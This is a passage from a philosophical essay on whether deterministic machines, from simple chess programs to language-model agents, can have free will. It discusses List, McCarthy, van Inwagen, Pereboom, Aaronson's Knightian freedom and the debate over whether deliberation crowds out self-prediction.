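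Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) distinguishes a "narrow" reading of possibility, which Taylor and Dennett regard as typical of incompatibilists, from a broader one. Their main example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were". Austin added that further experiments might confirm his belief, but those experiments would take place in different conditions, so they could confirm it only on the broader reading.

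Taylor and Dennett analyse "Austin could have holed the putt" as the claim that he holes it in at least one possible world in a set X. X should contain only worlds very similar to the actual one. Otherwise it might include a world in which a hopeless golfer holes the putt after years of lessons. But they see no good reason to limit X to worlds identical to the actual one in the moments before the putt.

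Information Philosopher objects that "I could have done otherwise" then means only that the speaker could have done otherwise if the past had been slightly different. That describes the broad reading fairly. The broad reading suits claims about ability, which people test by trying again in similar conditions, but it does not answer the incompatibilist's question of whether any move except B could have followed from the program's exact state. Information Philosopher also points out that a chess computer with a truly random source, such as a Geiger counter, would not repeat its games. Taylor and Dennett reply that such indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities or competences.

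Dennett also thinks that people and chess programs choose in broadly similar ways. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, he grants that Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov searched possible continuations very differently, but he denies that Kasparov chose his moves by entirely different means.

### List's three conditions

List draws on Dennett's work but argues that free will requires alternative possibilities, a claim Dennett sometimes denied. He proposes three conditions for free will that are each necessary and together sufficient.

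- *Intentional agency*: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: its intentional states are what make the difference to its actions.

List illustrates the last condition with a committee member who raises an arm to vote yes. The member would not have raised it without that intention, and would also have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. A detailed description of the member's brain would be too specific to identify what made the difference.

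List counts a system as having free will if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting all three conditions. In a 2024 draft, he set a stricter standard, requiring that this view be indispensable for understanding and predicting the system. In the later version, he treats explanatory success as evidence of a real capacity rather than as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

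List looks for alternatives in a deterministic machine by distinguishing the machine's detailed physical state from its state as an agent. Many detailed states can correspond to the same agent-level state. The following invented example has four detailed states, each with only one possible outcome.

| Detailed state | Agent-level state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | choosing a drink | orders water |
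| 2 | choosing a drink | orders water |
| 3 | choosing a drink | orders wine |
| 4 | asleep | orders nothing |

Only one outcome is possible given the system's detailed state, but both water and wine are possible given only that the agent is choosing a drink. List argues that this agent-level notion of possibility is the relevant one for free will, provided the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent that chooses.

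List denies that free will requires unpredictability, because an agent may be predictable precisely when it chooses for intelligible reasons. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but he still faces a choice and could order something else. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch in much the same way, and on List's view her success is no reason to doubt that Lloyd chose it.

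However, the restaurant example fits poorly with the argument from levels. If the agent-level state includes a firm dislike of alcohol, and agents choose what they prefer, then the agent-level description allows only one outcome, too. List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests a reply. Luther supposedly said that he could "do no other" when the authorities asked him to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther was able to renounce it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The alternatives in such cases are the options the agent evaluates, as in McCarthy's theory, even if the agent-level state does not leave them all open.

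McCarthy and List nevertheless disagree about the three-move program. McCarthy grants simple free will to chess programs, but List denies free will to a chess computer because a rule that assigns a next move to each position explains its moves equally well without mentioning choice. He attributes free will only if the explanation in terms of choice is clearly better. In a footnote, he allows that the rule may not have eliminated choice if it can't be stated without referring to the program's scoring function. This applies to the three-move example, where the rule selects B because B has the highest score.

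### Agents built on language models

List sets out criteria without claiming that any current AI system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, claimed in *AI and Ethics* in 2025 that some do. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he studied two agents powered by language models. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik" is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive function of today's unmanned aerial vehicles. The abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units. Such agents set their own goals, divide them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback.

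Martela attributes *functional* free will to an entity if observers need to assume free will to understand and predict what it does. He says in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will". List agrees with the general approach but rejects Martela's contrast between functional and physical free will. The contrast could suggest that the functional kind is a lesser form, whereas List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

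Voyager is a stronger example than Spitenik, which can show only what would follow if someone built such a drone. A planner that sets itself a goal and revises its plan after a failure fits McCarthy's description of comparing consequences better than a program that only reacts. To meet List's standard, though, a description of Voyager in terms of goals must be more than convenient. It must explain Voyager's behaviour clearly better than a description without goals or choices, and a chess computer's behaviour does not meet that test.

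### Whether agent-level possibilities are only ignorance

A sceptic could say that the agent-level alternatives in the table appear only because the agent-level description leaves out information. Anyone who learns that the detailed state is 3 knows that the agent will order wine. If so, List has built ignorance into the description rather than shown that it is irrelevant.

List answers that an agent-level description is not a poor substitute for a physical one. Explanations of voting or shopping have to treat people as choosing between options, and he takes the success of these explanations as evidence that the options are real, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. States 1, 2 and 3 also all correspond to choosing a drink, which is a fact about the system and not about anyone's knowledge. But this fact shows only that agents choosing a drink sometimes order water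 and sometimes wine, not that both are open to an agent in state 3.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that a system can be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one. He objects that the theories List relies on explain behaviour, not when people deserve blame, so the sense of choice those theories require may not be enough for moral responsibility. He adds that physical details can limit what is possible for an agent, which would undermine the separation of levels.

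List's account also depends on the observer's limits when he suggests that an AI system could qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically infeasible. Feasibility depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could work out a chess program's move by following its electronics, while a human player might only be able to rule out some moves as disastrous. The Martians might be able to explain a system without mentioning choice even if human engineers could not. List can reply that infeasibility is only evidence of a capacity, but then he has to say what the capacity is. McCarthy's answer is the comparison of represented consequences, which does not depend on the observer, since the Martians would also find the three moves and their scores in memory.

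### Whether the account is too cheap

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue goals flexibly without a person intervening in real time. It warns that developers could avoid blame by claiming that the system made the decision. It proposes three levels instead, with functional autonomy as the lowest. The second, strong free will, requires a system to revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values. The third, moral responsibility, also requires sensitivity to norms and reasons. The critique places all current AI systems at the lowest level.

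List answers the worry about blame by holding that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. A developer therefore cannot infer from "the system chose" that the system is to blame, let alone that the developer is not. The critique is also wrong that List treats agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries without causal power, since his condition of causal control requires intentional states to make a difference to actions.

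The objection about the origin of goals is harder to answer. Following the philosopher Robert Kane, the critique argues that a goal written by a developer does not originate in the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. The greedy John program never evaluates whether more money is better. List replies that nobody controls everything that shaped their character, so requiring complete control would rule out free will for people too. But many people meet the weaker requirement of being able to revise their goals, which List's conditions do not include. The critique also claims that revising goals requires consciousness, because caring about values involves feeling. This claim needs a separate argument, since a program could rank its goals and replace one without feeling anything.

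### Robots, feelings and perceived free will

Surveys suggest that many people connect free will with consciousness. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes a future with humanoid robots that look, talk and act just like humans but have metal and plastic bodies and very sophisticated computers instead of brains. According to Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), people were more inclined to attribute free will to robots when told that the robots were conscious. Subjective experience, especially emotion, mattered most to them. The critique of List takes the relevant emotions to be those involved in holding people responsible, such as guilt, pride and regret.

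In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) contrasted actions produced by conscious states with actions that fit a person's long-standing values, motivations and character. People considered conscious production much more important for free will. This is a problem for any account of free will that requires only choosing in line with one's preferences, since a system could do that unconsciously.

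The critique claims that people grant robots free will *only* if they presume the robots are conscious. Conscious Entities reports a weaker result: people are more willing to grant free will to conscious robots, which doesn't mean they refuse it to all others. Surveys of what people believe also don't settle what free will is. List regards consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A hypothetical being that behaved like a person but had no experiences could meet his three conditions, and a being that only had experiences might control nothing.

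The surveys still matter for List because he says his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, and he cites common sense to support requiring alternatives. If common sense also requires feeling, he has to explain why he follows it on alternatives but not on feeling. He does give a methodological reason, a preference for definitions with few built-in assumptions, but this is a reason to depart from the ordinary concept. McCarthy's theory depends less on ordinary usage. He wrote that readers whose philosophy forbade them to call his version real free will could call it "imitation free will", and his claims about how a program chooses would remain the same.

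## The view that not knowing one's choice does not make it free

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has long wanted to talk to. The man doesn't feel confined because he doesn't know about the lock, and he is happy to stay. Locke concluded that he stays willingly but is not free to leave, whether or not he knows the door is locked.

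On a fourth view of deterministic choice, a machine's output is not free just because the machine cannot foresee it. Its ignorance may explain why it would feel free. But the three-move program has the same options whether or not its memory holds a correct forecast of its move, so ignorance cannot give it those options. A compatibilist can accept this argument, since it doesn't assume that anyone lacks free will. Incompatibilists go further and argue that the output was never up to the machine.

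### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out the best-known argument for incompatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, people's acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Nobody has any say over those laws or over what happened before they were born, so nobody has any say over the consequences either.

In the formal version, N p means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. P0 describes the whole world at some moment in the remote past, L states the laws of nature, and P is any truth about what someone does. The argument uses two rules.

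```
Alpha:  if p is necessarily true, then N p
Beta:   if N p and N (if p then q), then N q
```

The derivation has seven steps.

1. Necessarily, if P0 and L are true, then P is true. (This is determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P0 is true, then if L is true, P is true. (This restates step 1.)
3. N (if P0, then if L then P). (From step 2, by Alpha.)
4. N P0. (No one has a choice about the remote past.)
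5. N (if L then P). (From steps 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N L. (No one has a choice about the laws.)
7. N P. (From steps 5 and 6, by Beta.)

For the program that scores three moves and plays B, P0 is its code, its starting state and the position on the board. L is the fact that the hardware carries out the code as written, and P is the fact that the program plays B. The program did not write its code or set up the board, and it cannot make its processor add wrongly, so it has no choice about playing B. Anyone can confirm the program's version of step 1 by comparing the three scores, whereas physicists can doubt that the world is deterministic. Because the programmer did have a choice about the code, N has to change to mean that *the program* has no choice.

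None of the seven steps concerns what anyone knows, so the conclusion follows whether or not the program can foresee its move. Even if the theorems about self-prediction are correct, they do not make any of the steps false.

### Which step compatibilists reject

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to rule Beta. It also works for a machine that could have tossed a truly random coin but did not. The machine had no choice about the fact that the coin did not land heads, since tossing it would not have guaranteed heads. For the same reason, it had no choice about the fact that the coin did not land tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that the machine had no choice about the coin landing neither way, but it did have a choice, because it could have tossed the coin.

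Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample in 2000 and redefined N. Under the new definition, someone has no choice about a fact only if nothing they could do might result in its being false. The coin might have landed heads if the machine had tossed it, so the machine did have a choice about the coin's not landing heads, and the counterexample fails. The argument about the three-move program still works under the new definition.

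The more common compatibilist reply concerns what "having a choice" means. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis distinguished two abilities. Nobody can break a law of nature, for example by throwing a stone faster than light. But a person whose hand is on the desk may still be able to raise it, even if determinism is true and raising it would have required a different past or different laws. Lewis thought a small departure from the actual laws would have occurred just before she moved, and that she would not have caused it. He argued that N L, in the sense in which it is clearly true, doesn't imply that she was unable to raise her hand.

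McCarthy's definition of "can" has a similar structure, since it changes a part's outgoing signals but not its rule or its past. If the three-move program had played A from the same state, something would have had to interfere with its normal operation. That doesn't give the program the power to cause malfunctions. Taylor and Dennett instead vary the earlier state slightly, which in effect rejects how the argument uses step 4.

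An incompatibilist can answer that Locke's prisoner also leaves the room in a slightly different world, one where nobody turned the key. The compatibilist can fairly respond that the lock would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave, but nothing would stop the program from playing A if A had the highest score. They still disagree about whether a real ability must be one the agent could exercise given exactly the actual past, and the three-move program cannot settle that. But Lewis's reply does not rely on ignorance either, because the person at the desk may know that she is not going to raise her hand.

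### The programmer and the training process

A separate argument concerns where an action comes from, rather than whether the agent could have done otherwise. On this argument, the source of a machine's output is its programmer or its training process. The three-move program selects B because somebody wrote the rule that scores positions. A language model has no such handwritten rule. Its developers choose the training data, the method and a measure of output quality, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve by that measure. The developers may have no idea what the model will write, but the model did not choose its training any more than the chess program chose its scoring rule.

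In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson recalls a lawyer making a version of this argument about people. Clarence Darrow was defending Leopold and Loeb, two brilliant students in Chicago who murdered a fourteen-year-old boy to prove that they could get away with it, and he asked the court what heredity and environment might have driven them to it. When Aaronson asked his class what was wrong with this defence, a student answered that the judge and jury had no free will either. If physics determined the crime, it also determined the sentence. This reply refutes the idea that determinism obliges a court to be lenient, but it does not show that the two students were the source of what they did.

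The philosopher Derk Pereboom developed the argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) with four cases about a man named Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons.

- Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
- Strict training at home and in his community made Plum selfish.
- Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world.

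In all four cases, Plum weighs his reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum is not responsible under direct control, he is not responsible after a normal upbringing either. The cases in which Plum is programmed or trained describe software almost literally.

A compatibilist can look for a difference between the cases in the series. The Blums' rule that a robot is not autonomous if an outside operator controls its decision, for instance, separates direct control from programming. Others go through the cases in reverse and conclude that the programmed Plum is as responsible as the ordinary one. Both answers are hard to accept, since many people find it hard to blame a man whom someone programmed to kill. Computational sourcehood, the idea that no simulation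 can reproduce an agent's choices without reproducing its states, does not remove this difficulty, because the programmed Plum could also be the source of his choices in that sense.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, who objected that Wolfram had explained only apparent freedom, also helped turn the demand for origination into a precise test. He, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They named it after Lovelace because she had said that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. An artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions.

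- It produces a certain output.
- The output is not a hardware fluke but the result of processes that the agent can repeat.
- The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

The Collatz program fails the test because its author can explain every step that led to 111, even though the author could not have guessed that number. The test is therefore stricter than Turing's standard of surprise, since the designer must be unable to explain the output afterwards as well as unable to foresee it.

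Under the last condition, a machine fails if its designer can fully explain it. Whether any other deterministic machine could pass depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the steps is enough, no deterministic computer passes, because the designer can repeat the run and record every step. If a person has to be able to follow the explanation, large neural networks may pass easily, since their developers often cannot say why a network gave one answer rather than another. But then a machine could stop counting as an originator because somebody invented a better tool for inspecting networks, even though the machine itself had not changed.

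The second reading has the fault that the fourth view finds in arguments from self-prediction, except that here it is the designer who lacks the knowledge. If not knowing its own output doesn't make a machine free, it is hard to see why the designer's inability to explain that output should make the machine an originator. The first reading avoids this fault but may imply that people can't originate anything either. Suppose neuroscientists could explain a poem step by step from the structure of the poet's brain and what she had read. Most people would still say that she wrote it. Anyone who agrees needs another reason to deny that a machine whose output can be explained can originate something.

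### Alice's sealed prediction

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that being predictable by *others* does matter to freedom. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he rejects the idea that limits on self-prediction could make someone free. His objection involves two characters, Alice and Bob.

Suppose Bob is a deterministic program that takes an hour to answer a question. Alice has a copy of his code, his starting state and the question, and her computer is twice as fast. After half an hour she has his answer. She seals it in an envelope and opens it once Bob has replied.

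Lloyd's theorems don't rule out her forecast, because she has time for the extra steps that a general predictor sometimes needs. MacKay's argument and Ismael's box don't apply either, since Bob never sees the card. He also can't defy the forecast by working it out himself, because her copy of him makes the same attempt.

Bob cannot know his answer before he computes it, but Alice could know it first with only somewhat more computing power than Bob. If his inability made him free, his freedom would be only the lack of a faster computer. Aaronson wrote in a comment on his own blog that he does not see how complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems take, clarifies free will much. However, the objection does not apply to Lloyd's explanation of the *feeling* of freedom.

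In the earlier lecture, Aaronson treats unpredictability by others as "somehow necessary" for free will, though not sufficient. He thinks people would agree that a box had no free will if they could predict its output without looking inside it. He would be convinced that he has no free will himself if he made a choice and were then shown a card with a correct prediction of it.

### Knightian freedom

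Aaronson's alternative takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk because the odds are known, while someone facing Knightian uncertainty has no basis for assigning any odds. Aaronson uses "Knightian freedom" to mean physical unpredictability that even probabilities cannot capture, and that better measuring instruments could not remove even in principle. Quantum randomness alone is not enough, because its probabilities can be known. For example, a carbon-14 atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 5,730 years, though nobody can predict exactly when it will decay.

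Aaronson rejects the common argument that free will is incoherent because an action is either determined or random, and neither is freedom. He replies that "not determined" doesn't imply "random", since computer scientists often reason about several possible events without giving them probabilities. A sorting algorithm, for example, has to work on every list, and its designer need not know how likely each one is. A student objected that quantum mechanics always gives a probability distribution over a measurement's results. Aaronson answered that it does so only if one knows both the system's state and the measurement.

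He concentrates on prediction because he considers determinism a poor question. In a reply quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019), he argues that whether the world is deterministic depends only on how it is described, since anyone can make a random theory deterministic by adding a hidden list of all the results. He thinks the question of whether someone's behaviour can be predicted without destroying them is about the world itself.

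A person could have Knightian freedom only if something prevented others from copying the relevant details of her brain. One candidate is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no process can copy an unknown quantum state. Such a state can be moved, but only if the original is lost. Aaronson speculates that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", are left over from the early universe and that nobody could assign even probabilities to them. Freebits could influence what people do if tiny physical effects can determine whether a nerve cell fires.

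On this picture, the laws of physics hold everywhere, and the freedom lies in the universe's initial conditions. *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, a Scientific American report on one of Aaronson's talks, describes the idea in its subtitle as how choices today affect the universe at its origin. When a reader of his blog asked how the proposal answers van Inwagen's consequence argument, Aaronson took the question as a joke. But the proposal does suggest a way to deny step 4. If present choices help to settle some microscopic facts about the remote past, people may have a say over part of P0. Van Inwagen could object that a fact about the past does not become up to someone just because nobody could have known it earlier.

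### Copying and rerunning

An ordinary digital computer has no Knightian freedom, because any uncertainty about its output can be measured as a probability. A technician can pause it, copy its memory to an identical machine and give both the same input, and the copy will do what the original does. If the program uses pseudorandom numbers, the technician copies the generator's state too. A truly random source can make the two machines differ, but the technician can rerun the program from the saved state many times to estimate the probability of each output. If the program outputs "yes" in 700 of 1,000 runs, the chance of "yes" is about 70 per cent. The memory can be copied because the machine stores each bit as a large-scale physical quantity, such as an electric charge, which a circuit can read without destroying it.

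A student suggested simulating a person many times to find the probabilities of her choices. Aaronson asked what follows if, as in real life, she can't be restarted for repeated trials. That alone would make the difference between people and computers a practical one. It would be a difference in principle only if the details that matter can't be copied. The strengths of the connections between nerve cells are large-scale facts and presumably can be copied. If they are enough to predict behaviour, even only in terms of probabilities, people are in the same position as computers. Aaronson regards this as an open empirical question. He adds that a brain could store information in an uncopyable form without being a quantum computer.

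He also argues that a perfect predictor of a person's choices would need almost every fact about her. She could base a decision on the number of letters in her first-grade teacher's name, so there is no way to know in advance which facts can be left out. The predictor would have to simulate her so accurately that it created a copy of her.

A student pointed out that limited data would be enough most of the time, and Aaronson agreed. He had once written a simple program to predict which of two keys, "f" or "d", people would press next. It was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, because people who try to type randomly alternate too often. Aaronson could not beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. The program did no better than chance against only one student, who said that he had "just used his free will".

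Being made of silicon does not prevent a computer from having Knightian freedom, since one that took some of its instructions from an uncopyable source would have as much of it as the source does. Aaronson discusses a machine that uses a gerbil in this way, and he is willing to attribute Knightian unpredictability to the gerbil. An ordinary computer can also receive inputs that nobody can foresee, such as a user's next message. The technician can then say only what the machine will do for each possible message, and any Knightian uncertainty belongs to the user.

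Aaronson does not claim that people have Knightian freedom. He is sceptical of the freebit proposal, which he describes as merely the one account he could think of based on physics he understands, and he sets aside the more metaphysical aspects of free will because they may be beyond science. One reader asked how anyone could tell a freebit from an ordinary random particle, since both would look the same to a detector. Another objected to the cosmic background radiation as a carrier of freebits. The radiation comes from a hot plasma that physicists understand well, and this plasma seems more likely to screen off any earlier freebits than to supply them. Aaronson answered that Stephen Hawking had reasoned similarly about the radiation from black holes and now appears to have been wrong. But he conceded that if a closer study of the plasma confirmed the objection, it would rule out the background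 radiation as a carrier.

### Whether being predictable makes anyone less free

The objection that randomness does not give an agent control also applies to freebits. If an unpredictable particle tips Anna's decision from the train to the bus, she does not gain control over the particle just because nobody can assign it a probability. Connecting a computer to a gerbil makes the computer harder to predict, but hardly gives it more control over its choices. Aaronson claims only that unpredictability is necessary for freedom, so this objection does not refute him, but it does show that his account leaves out what else freedom requires.

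One reply disputes the necessity claim itself with an everyday example. A woman finds a wallet full of cash, and her brother is certain she will return it because he knows how honest she is. His correct prediction does not suggest that she was less free than a stranger whose behavior nobody could predict. List makes the same point about friends who know that he dislikes alcohol. Under the card test, however, the woman would have to conclude that she had no free will in the matter.

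The reply is weaker when a prediction is not based on the person's reasons. Aaronson's program predicted keystrokes without representing why people pressed the keys. They were trying to be random, and its success showed that they were failing because of a habit they had not noticed. Their predictability did reveal a lack of control. Alice's simulation of Bob is more like the brother's prediction than the program's, because if Bob weighs reasons, her copy weighs them too. An incompatibilist can still say that the honest woman did not choose her honesty, so the reply does not answer the argument from origin.

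A sealed prediction also does not change how Bob chooses. He goes through the same steps for the same reasons whether Alice's envelope contains the right answer, the wrong one or a blank card, so if he would have been free without the envelope, he is free with it. But Aaronson treats the card as evidence that enough information to settle the answer existed before Bob had finished, not as a constraint on Bob. If that earlier information threatens Bob's freedom, the threat existed before Alice copied anything, and the argument for it has to be van Inwagen's or the argument from origin.

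## Whether a chooser must be ignorant of what it will choose

Alice's sealed card cannot affect Bob's answer, because he never reads it. A chooser's forecast of her own choice may affect that choice, since she may have the forecast in mind while she decides. Lloyd thinks choosers feel free because they have no general way to make such a forecast, and MacKay argued that nobody could give them one they would have to accept. But if choosing is comparing options, a chooser could have a correct forecast and still choose.

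Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and later Isaac Levi, went further than Lloyd and MacKay by holding that someone deciding what to do should have no credence at all about which option she will take. In Levi's phrase, deliberation "crowds out" prediction. The thesis covers only her own credence about the choice she is making now. She may still be 70 per cent confident that she will order tea tomorrow, and a waiter may be just as confident that she will order it today.

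Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, someone deciding between tea and coffee must regard each option as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain that she will order tea. Under the strong thesis, she should not assign any probability to ordering tea or to ordering coffee, although she may be certain that she will order one of them.

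### A bet on tea

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. If she will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is 0.4. The method works because she has no influence over whether it rains.

Suppose a chooser likes tea and coffee equally and is about to order one of them. Someone offers her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if she orders tea. She now has four courses of action, since she can buy the ticket or decline it and, in either case, order tea or coffee.

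| | Orders tea | Orders coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | gains 60 cents | loses 40 cents |
| Declines the ticket | gains nothing | gains nothing |

She buys the ticket and orders tea. By Ramsey's method, this would show that her credence in ordering tea was at least 0.4. But her purchase shows only that she likes money and controls what she orders. She would have paid even 90 cents for a ticket on either drink, and then ordered that drink. The method would then give her a credence of at least 0.9 in whichever drink the seller picked, and credences of 0.9 in both drinks would add up to more than 1.

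In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) explain that a bet on one's own current act simply adds a reward to that act. They compare the choices in Ramsey's model to a row of switches that the agent sets as she likes. An observer can work out her beliefs about the world from the settings, but a bet on one of the settings only gives her a reason to set that switch a certain way.

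Levi's own argument starts from someone who prefers tea. She would pay any price up to the full dollar for the tea ticket, because she can order tea and collect. If her credence matches that price, she is certain that she will order tea, and by the weak thesis coffee is no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, so only rational options would remain, and no principle of rational choice would ever rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have a credence about her own act. He argues that if she can't use such a credence to set fair bets or calculate what her options are worth, it is a "useless epiphenomenon", an idle by-product of her thinking, though he does not claim that it is contradictory.

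### Hard to measure or not there

A bet measures credence poorly when offering it changes how likely the event is. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), accepted this but denied that it makes self-prediction impossible. The decision theorist James Joyce replied in the same year that credences about one's own acts are coherent but difficult to measure with bets. A hot thermometer dipped into a drop of water changes the drop's temperature, but the drop had a temperature beforehand. Likewise, before anyone offers her a bet, the tea drinker may remember that she ordered tea on seventy of the last hundred afternoons and think she will probably order it again.

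Rabinowicz also argued that someone who doubts whether she will order tea might hesitate to buy the ticket. Levi answered that she controls the combination of buying the ticket and ordering tea, so she cannot have that doubt. If she could not rely on herself to order tea, she would not be deciding whether to order it. Levi is right about the offer in the example, but his answer explains only why her purchase reveals no expectation. She may still have had one before anyone offered her a ticket.

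Spohn's other argument is that such credences have no work to do. Decision theorists usually calculate the value of an act as follows.

```
value of act A = sum over states S of
                 P(S given A) × worth of doing A in state S
```

Suppose Anna thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being late if she takes the train and a 30 per cent chance if she takes the bus. She decides using both numbers and how much she minds being late, but not the probability that she will take the train. Joyce agrees that she shouldn't use that probability, and says it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

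Joyce thinks an agent's credences about her own choices help explain how she comes to a decision. As Liu and Price describe his model, Anna becomes more confident that she will decide on the train as the train looks better to her, and she has decided once she is certain. Her confidence is self-fulfilling, so each increase is evidence for itself. Joyce adds that Anna can regard taking the train as under her control only if she is sure that deciding to take it will lead her to do so. He thinks this requires her to have credences about her decisions and acts too. Liu and Price reply that, as Ramsey held, she can be sure what would follow from a decision without having any credence about whether she will make it.

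Liu and Price also think that Joyce and Levi disagree less than it seems. Joyce describes a growing belief where Ramsey would describe an intention taking shape, and Ramsey would speak of a belief only after Anna had formed the intention. Joyce also holds that someone deliberating may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this is the correct part of the Spohn–Levi thesis.

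### Gaps in belief

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis. If it were true, people would lose their credences about what they will choose every time they deliberated rationally, and he argues that this would undermine several foundations of probability theory. One is the rule that people should revise their credences in response to new evidence. Under the thesis, a credence would disappear because someone started to deliberate, not because of new evidence.

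*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several of Hájek's examples. In one, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether she will worry. In another, someone forms a credence about what an unidentified person will choose, then discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if her credence vanished at that moment. Hájek also points out that choosers usually have better evidence about their choices than onlookers do, and onlookers are allowed credences.

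Liu and Price answer that such gaps occur whenever updating a belief takes time. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her as 75 per cent confident, and she has not yet arrived at a new figure.

They also imagine two machines that choose at random. Partial Dice Head tosses a coin inside itself and moves left on heads and right on tails. It can keep thinking during the toss, so if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of one half in each direction. Total Dice Head unplugs its own processor and tosses that instead, so it cannot have a credence about anything until a separate part plugs the processor back in.

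An ordinary computer can work like Partial Dice Head, with one routine scoring moves while another estimates from past games which move will score highest. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an agent with a similar division. Its self-model gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. Its environment model gives the probability of what the agent will observe next if it takes a given action. The agent updates its beliefs about itself and its surroundings together, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. It is therefore at least mathematically possible for an agent to assign probabilities to its own next action.

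Levi could answer that such a number is not a credence in his sense. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute depends on what "credence", "agent" and "deliberation" mean. For example, a woman's phone might estimate from her past orders and bookings how likely she is to choose each dish. She has a credence about every order she makes if the phone counts as part of her, but she has none while she is ordering if a credence has to be a disposition to bet.

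According to Liu and Price, deliberation changes the question. The owner of a guesthouse asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. The guest has to answer the first question by making up his mind, and until he has done so, thinking about the second only leads him back to the first. The philosopher Richard Moran described a similar pattern in beliefs. If someone asks a person whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not about herself. Liu and Price's point seems right about the guest, but it does not mean that he lacks information. He may know that he had toast on six of the last seven mornings, which gives him a basis for a credence, though he still has to make up his mind.

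### Two marathons

Self-prediction causes more trouble when a choice is hard to carry out. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction: it's complicated* (2016) discusses the philosopher Berislav Marušić's example of a woman deciding whether to train for a marathon. She has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions, so on that evidence she has a 30 per cent chance of keeping this one. Ignoring the evidence would be irrational, but it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to do something she expects not to do.

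In a variant, she never breaks an exercise resolution, but she can run only if she wins a starting place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30 per cent. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova thinks the woman herself should view them differently, because she can decide to keep training but not to win the lottery. If she treats her perseverance as another lottery, she mistakes something that is up to her for something that isn't, and she may give up as a result.

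Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not exclude it. The woman should not ignore the 30 per cent figure, because it is evidence that training is hard and that she may need help. Likewise, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying alone in a stressful month. Vavova is less sure how to express this in probabilities. The woman might be more confident than the statistics suggest, or she might treat the statistics as weaker evidence in her own case than in the lottery. The first option would violate a widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances.

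Vavova's thesis is easier to defend than Levi's, but her marathon case does not directly test his. It is uncertain whether the woman will get up and run on a cold morning in two months, but that is a later choice. Ramsey allowed predictions about later choices, writing that someone can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by separating her future self from her present one. The woman can therefore predict whether she will run while deciding whether to sign up today.

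### Knowing by deciding

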